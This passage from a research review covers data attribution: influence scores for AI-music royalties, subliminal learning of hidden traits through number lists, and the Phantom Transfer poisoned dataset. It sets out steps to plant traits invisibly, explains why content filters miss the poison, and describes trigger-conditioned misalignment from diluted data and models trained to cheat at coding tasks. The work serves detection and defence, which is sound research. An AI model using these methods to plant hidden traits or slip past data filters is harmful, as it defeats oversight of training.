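| MUCS | 0.897 | 0.843 | 0.757 |

The method that Choi and colleagues adapted was barely better than chance, and on artworks a plain similarity search found influential images much more often. The method also did no better than guessing in GUDA's test on styles, although Murata and colleagues used only 20 of the 400 images in each style to limit computation. The music version uses different settings and might work better, but these results are a good reason to check the method by retraining a music model before paying anyone based on its scores.

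MUCS shows that the idea can work, though much of its advantage comes from a small technical change. The loss of a diffusion model varies a lot with the random noise added to an image, so Serrà and colleagues use the same noise before and after unlearning. Without this step, the scores on photographs fell by 19%. The figures in the table average four measures of how much a picture changed, but on one of them, CLIP, similarity search found more influential images than MUCS did for photographs.

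### Songs that rank highly for everything

*ARIA* (Han, Panahi and Tatar, 2026) found that some influence methods, when applied to an audio model, return much the same songs whatever the model generates. It proposes checking for this before trusting any scores. On a model that generates musical notes, the paper's checks ranked four attribution methods in the same order as retraining did.

*Functional Dependency beyond Similarity* (2026) concludes that a few songs would therefore receive part of every royalty payment. It proposes splitting each score into a song's influence on the whole model, on a group of similar outputs and on one particular output. In the royalty simulation by Deng and colleagues, however, the top excerpts were nearly as varied as random ones, so the problem must depend on the model or the method.

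A song may rank highly for every output because it improves nearly all of them, as a clear recording of common chord patterns could. A fixed fee might then be a fair reward. But a flaw in the method can also cause high rankings. With one setting that Choi and colleagues tried, some very short tracks kept appearing for unrelated songs because of how the loss was averaged over silence, so royalties based on those rankings would reward owners for having short tracks.

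### Showing users similar songs

A simpler approach is to show people the training songs that sound most like the output. Barnett, Flores García and Pardo did this in *Exploring Musical Roots* (2024) for VampNet, an open music model trained on 5 million audio clips. They compared two audio encoders and checked the results in a listening study. According to *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026), the similarity rankings largely matched what listeners heard.

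The search establishes only that two recordings sound alike, but someone using such a list might think that the model copied the first song, or that the first song should get the largest payment. The term "influence attribution" in the title of Barnett and colleagues' paper encourages these stronger interpretations.

To find out how users interpret the list, researchers could add a very similar song that wasn't in the training data and ask users whether it influenced the output. Users who understand the list as a guide to related music should say they can't tell. The list would still be useful to them, since a songwriter who hears an uncomfortably close match can change the melody before releasing the song, whatever caused the match.

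### Paying for resemblance or for influence

The best argument for paying artists by resemblance is that people can check it by listening. A musician who disputes a payment can play both songs to an independent listener, without access to the model or its training data. Copyright disputes already involve this kind of comparison. In *AI Music Attribution Is Not Copyright Clearance* (2026), the musicologist Brian McBrearty calls paying artists by scored influence nonsensical from a copyright standpoint, but he concedes that this may not matter. Labels and AI companies can agree to pay for things that copyright doesn't protect.

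The argument for paying artists by influence is that the company should pay for what it used. Paying by resemblance can send money to an artist whose work made no difference to the output, as the false attribution rates for images suggest, and gives nothing to artists whose work influenced the output without resembling it. It also favours whoever is closest to a common sound. If 500 bands play the same kind of punk, a generated punk song will be slightly closer to one of them, perhaps because of the drum recording, and that band would collect the money.

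Paying by influence can have equally odd results. If the training data contains a famous song and 200 cover versions, royalties based on leave-one-out scores would give the song's writer almost nothing, because the song was popular enough to be covered. Treating the original and its covers as one unit would help, but the choice of units would then affect incomes as much as the scores do.

The more practical objection is that nobody outside the company can check the scores. Two reasonable methods may name different songs, and the study of FU-AUTHOR showed that altering a model can cut payments without removing an author's style. A contract could partly address this by requiring occasional audits. For example, the company could retrain a smaller model without one label's catalogue and compare the effect with the label's share of the payments. On current evidence, such a scheme is easier to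 defend for catalogues or styles than for single songs, because experimenters can directly test the effect of removing a large group.

The industry hasn't settled on either approach. Water & Music's *How music AI attribution actually works* reports that Musical AI, Sureel and Soundverse promise to track influence inside the model, while LANDR, Source Audio and Lemonaide pay each contributor according to their share of the dataset. Venable's *Attribution, Compensation, and Economics* (2026) says some companies call detailed attribution unrealistic. Dividing the money by dataset share is easy to check and requires no theory of influence, but it pays the same for a song that shaped thousands of outputs as for one whose removal would have made little difference.

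A scheme can have both a checkable record and a causal test when users supply the music as input. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* describes systems that record which music went into a particular generation, for instance when a user uploads a song and asks for something similar. The company can then run the model again without that song, using the same prompt and random noise, to hear what difference it made. This takes seconds and requires no training run, but it covers only the songs that users supply. The musicians whose work trained the model would still need to be paid in some other way.

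## Traits passed on by text that does not show them

The hidden influencers that Deng and colleagues found were still music, even though they didn't sound like the generated music. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, the training data and the resulting behaviour have nothing visible in common. For example, a language model trained on lists of numbers starts to name owls as its favourite animal because the model that wrote the numbers preferred owls.

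Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with openly available models:

1. Instruct a language model, the teacher, to love a certain animal.
2. Have it continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune the original model, now called the student, on 10,000 of these replies, leaving out the instruction about the animal.
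4. Ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each, and count the answers that name the teacher's favourite.

A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that prefers cats may answer "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it only for cats, pandas, penguins and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues also produced it for eagles, owls and wolves by changing the training settings, but could not produce it for dolphins.

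These experiments need careful controls. *Measuring Subliminal Trait Transfer with Confusion Matrices* warns that fine-tuning on almost any data can shift a model's stated favourites, and that researchers may be tempted to report only the animals for which transfer worked. Qwen named wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. In one of the settings Nief and colleagues tried, training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher lowered this to 1.0%.

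The effect also depends on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Qwen's default prompt tells the model that it is Qwen. The table shows how often students of the wolf-loving teacher named wolves, with the same training settings throughout:

| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
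| Qwen | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

In each column, the student trained with that column's prompt has the highest figure. Testing a student with a different prompt could therefore miss the preference completely.

### Why the teacher and student need a common starting point

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, note that Qwen picks up almost none of the preference when it trains on numbers written by GPT-4o. The numbers therefore don't carry the preference in a form that any model could pick up. Cloud and colleagues explain this by the initial parameters that a teacher and student share.

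Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and the teacher takes one small step towards the trait:

Δ_teacher = −ε·∇L(trait).

Let J be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the outputs on the number prompts respond to each parameter. The teacher's step changes those outputs by about J·Δ_teacher. The student then takes a step to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. With learning rate η, this step is

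Δ_student = η·Jᵀ·J·Δ_teacher.

To a first approximation, the student's loss on the trait changes by

∇L(trait)ᵀ·Δ_student = −(η/ε)·‖J·Δ_teacher‖².

The right-hand side is never positive, so imitating the teacher can't move the student away from the trait. The prompts don't have to concern the trait, as long as the teacher's step changed its outputs on them at least slightly.

This no longer holds if the student starts from different parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b. It outputs a + b, and its preference for owls is b. The teacher raises b by 0.1, so its output rises by 0.1. A student with the same structure can match this by raising a and b by 0.05 each, which strengthens its preference for owls. A student that outputs a − b would instead raise a by 0.05 and lower b by 0.05. Its output would match the first student's, but its preference for owls would weaken.

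Small networks behave as the argument predicts. Chauhan and Shah, in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, describe a student that trains on pure noise and still acquires its teacher's ability to recognise handwritten digits, provided the two began with the same parameters. However, the proof covers only small steps, and a language model takes many steps on sampled numbers. For language models, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the instruction to love owls has roughly the same effect on the teacher as adding a fixed vector to its activations, and that fine-tuning teaches the student a similar vector.

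### Finding the numbers responsible

A BM25 search of the training data for "My favourite animal is the dog" would give every list of numbers a score of zero. An embedding model would rank the lists, but their order would have no clear connection to dogs. Influence scores don't depend on shared content, so they could in principle identify the numbers responsible.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this on three models, with three animals each. They ranked either whole lists or single tokens by EK-FAC or gradient similarity, then trained new students on only the top or bottom tenth. For comparison, they used divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different favourite animals would have written different numbers. Finding these tokens requires access to such teachers, which an investigator may not have.

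When a Qwen student learned from a dog-loving teacher, training on the 10% of tokens that EK-FAC ranked highest produced as strong a preference for dogs as training on all the data. The ranking was much less reliable for elephants. Across all nine combinations, the gap between students trained on EK-FAC's top and bottom tokens ranged from 0.25 to 1.30 times the full effect of subliminal learning. Divergence tokens usually did better, and gradient similarity had no significant effect in more than a third of the settings.

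Ranking whole lists worked less well, perhaps because the important tokens are scattered over many lists. On the largest model, no method clearly worked for any preference except dogs. In some token-level tests, the lowest-ranked tokens produced about as much of the preference as the highest-ranked ones, when they should have weakened it. Weckbecker and colleagues don't know why. Their results show that influence scores can find causes that a search by content would miss, but a user couldn't rely on the scores without retraining to check them.

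Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, then removed the teacher. They trained Llama-3.2-1B on uniformly random numbers, which hardly changed its preference for elephants, at just under 20% of answers. They estimated how each number affected that preference, and trained new students that skipped some of the numbers when calculating the loss. Skipping the 27% least favourable to elephants raised the share of elephant answers to 80%, while skipping the most favourable lowered it almost to zero and skipping random ones made little difference. The numbers that worked best varied from model to model, and even between training runs that differed only in their random seed or the order of the data.

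### Phantom Transfer

Phantom Transfer is a set of poisoned and clean training data that Draganov and colleagues built to test defences. The data consists of short answers to ordinary requests. In the version that favours the United Kingdom, one answer defines an API as "A software intermediary." Models trained on such answers still become more likely to name the United Kingdom as a favourite. Other versions favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan and Stalin. Unlike subliminal learning with numbers, the effect crosses model families, so answers written by Google's Gemma 3 can change GPT-4.1.

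Filtering by visible content fails. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model a full description of the attack and asked it to pick out the poisoned answers. It flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of them, depending on the target. After they removed the flagged answers from the Reagan data, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 64% of the time, compared with 80% after they removed a random tenth of the data. They also trained a classifier on known poisoned examples to sort text into five categories, the four targets and clean text, and it was right about 30% of the time.

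Draganov and colleagues also made a set of texts that openly praised the targets. In most tests, these texts changed the students less than the subtle ones did, yet a search for documents that look like the behaviour would have ranked them first.

### What GradDiff identifies

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) uses the Phantom Transfer data to test whether attribution can do better. The two tasks are naming the hidden trait and finding documents that can be changed to remove it. For each of the four targets, the experiments used 4,000 poisoned answers, each paired with a clean one. Gemma 3 was both teacher and student. Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written news report, summarises the results.

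GradDiff handles the first task, apparently by comparing the gradients from the poisoned answers with those from their clean counterparts and describing the difference with readable labels. Without being given the targets, it returned British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. Another method, ActDiff, which presumably compares activations, gave labels less obviously connected to the targets.

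GradDiff's labels name a theme without identifying the documents responsible. They are also vague about the trait, since "US politics" doesn't show whether the model now admires or dislikes Reagan. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) raises a related problem with its own method for discovering hidden traits, which always returns some direction in the model even if there is no trait to find. It recommends pushing the model along that direction to see whether its behaviour changes, and GradDiff's labels need a similar check.

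For the second task, Rosser and colleagues used other methods to choose about 40 of the poisoned answers (1%) and replaced them with clean ones. SwapMagic is their new variant of MAGIC, which works backwards through a saved training run.

| How the 1% was chosen | Answers that mention the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model that reads the documents | 54% |
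| MAGIC | 37% |
| SwapMagic | 31% |

Methods that follow the training run therefore found far more effective replacements than reading did. In the reverse test, Rosser and colleagues swapped poisoned answers into half of the clean data. The mention rate was 66% when SwapMagic chose the swaps, compared with 5% when the language model chose them and 0% when they were chosen at random.

But some of the change in the first test may come from the new answers, as in Luo and colleagues' rewriting test, so the result doesn't show that the 40 documents taught the model half of its preference. Long and Paulo's results also show that a well-chosen edit can change a trait by more than the original data contributed to it. Removing the same 40 documents without replacing them would be a better test of what they caused. According to Barlark, replacing documents generally worked better than dropping them,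 and even random replacement helped somewhat.

The methods also require a lot of compute. Rosser and colleagues describe Phantom Transfer as an unrealistically easy test, because the effects of changing the data are unusually simple to estimate. Their first attempts in more realistic settings failed.

### Whether the data has a hidden style

A defender of similarity search could reply that poisoned data resembles the teacher's other writing. Authors leave traces in their use of words that readers hardly notice, as Hamilton did with "upon", and a language model might do the same. If so, a better measure of style could find the documents it wrote.

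Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, found a trace of the hidden target in poisoned datasets. They embedded every answer in a dataset, subtracted the embeddings of clean answers to the same prompts, and averaged the differences. They then found the 20 terms in a large vocabulary closest to the average. When the clean answers came from the same teacher as the poisoned ones, these terms included one related to the hidden target for 97% of datasets, and one related to a given wrong target 7% of the time. With clean answers from other models, the figures were 57% and 11%.

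The trace reflects both the topic and the teacher model's tendencies. For the pro-British data, the closest words included "telly" and "bloke" when GPT-4.1 was the teacher, but "Antiques" and "Vintage" when it was Gemma. The trace is also a property of the whole dataset. Jürß and Liò didn't use it to rank documents, and related methods have done badly at ranking them. Draganov and colleagues tried four filters based on text embeddings, and GPT-4.1 mini still named Reagan between 64% and 82% of the time after training on the remaining data.

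The teacher's wording seems to matter, but some of the effect survives paraphrasing. When another model rewrote every answer in the Reagan data, the share of answers naming Reagan was 60% for GPT-4.1 and 24% for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with about 80% for both after the random removal. Jürß and Liò also cite work by Gisler and colleagues in which a preference passed through faithful paraphrases, and even through text that explicitly contradicted it, so searching for text that expresses the preference would miss the text that passed it on.

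The number experiments separate style from topic more cleanly, since lists of numbers have no topic. The teacher leaves a trace in them at the divergence tokens, but that trace has little effect on a student that started from different parameters. Long and Paulo also produced a preference from numbers that no teacher wrote. In their experiment, information about elephants entered only through the choice of which numbers to skip, and that choice depended on one model's gradients. A perfect style detector might identify everything a particular teacher wrote, but it couldn't be used to predict which models that text would change. The user would also need to suspect the teacher already, because an answer about owls doesn't show how the teacher writes numbers.

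### From fine-tuning to pretraining

No published study seems to have tested whether traits pass invisibly between models in ordinary pretraining. One reason to expect a smaller effect there is that most web text comes from people, or from models that don't share the new model's starting parameters. Nief and colleagues also found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it. When they trained all the parameters, as pretraining does, the preference disappeared. LoRA can't be the whole explanation, though, because the small digit networks show transfer without it.

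Phantom Transfer doesn't need models to share a starting point. Draganov and colleagues suggest this is because different models learn the same associations between wording and subjects. That could make it a greater concern for pretraining, but they found that the effect depends on the poisoned share of the data. All the training answers were poisoned in their main experiments, whereas the poisoned share of a pretraining corpus would usually be tiny.

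However, dilution can also make data more harmful. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, all containing the same unusual instruction. The model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, much like an untrained one. When clean examples without the instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate rose to 16%, but only when the instruction was present. They suggest that the clean examples lead the model to associate the bad behaviour with the instruction instead of the task. A document's influence can therefore depend on the rest of the training data, and no one could detect this by comparing that document with the output.

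The results are most relevant to distillation, in which developers deliberately train one model on another's answers. Rosser and colleagues cite Conmy's *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits*, which found that negative emotion, blackmail and political censorship can pass from teacher to student, sometimes even after the documents that obviously show the trait are filtered out. But *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026), a study by the AI company CTGT, found no such inheritance in American models trained on a heavily censored Chinese model's answers to financial questions. The students improved at finance and were no more censored than before. Their starting parameters differed from the teacher's, which may have protected them, or financial answers may carry little trace of censorship. Training students from both families on the same answers would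 help decide between these explanations.
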